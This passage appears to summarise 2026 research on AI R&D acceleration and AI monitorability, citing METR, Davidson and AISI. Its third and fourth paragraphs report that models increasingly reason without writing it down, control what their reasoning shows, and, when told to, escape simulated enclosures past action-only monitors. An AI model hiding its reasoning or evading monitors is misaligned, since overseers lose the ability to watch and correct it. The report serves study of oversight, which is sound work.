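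METR also studied how much AI is speeding up its own development. Its main finding, as summarised in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), is that progress is roughly twice as fast as it was from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check this finding. In a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low. But it thought those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold, which gives little warning if experts still disagree months later about whether a model has crossed it.

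AI progress could be fast without a sudden jump. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) takes METR's findings as strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research. He takes them as only moderate evidence that progress will then accelerate all the way to superintelligence, because a shortage of computing power could hold it back. Even without a jump, faster progress leaves developers less time to learn from each system before the next one arrives.

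Detection may be getting harder at the same time. People who monitor AI agents often read the reasoning a model writes as it works. In December, AISI reported that models increasingly solve hard problems without writing down their reasoning, and that they are better at controlling what their written reasoning shows when asked to. When researchers told models to escape from weak simulated enclosures, recent models got past a monitor that saw only their actions more often than older ones did. These tests indicate what models can do when instructed, but they don't measure how likely models are to try to escape unprompted.

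In May, AISI described how the foundations of oversight were likely to erode. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, now find that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than they had anticipated. Researchers had correctly predicted the direction of the change by studying weaker systems, which is some evidence that AI development is continuous. They had underestimated how fast some of them would weaken, but could correct that mistake because they had seven months in which nothing irreversible happened.
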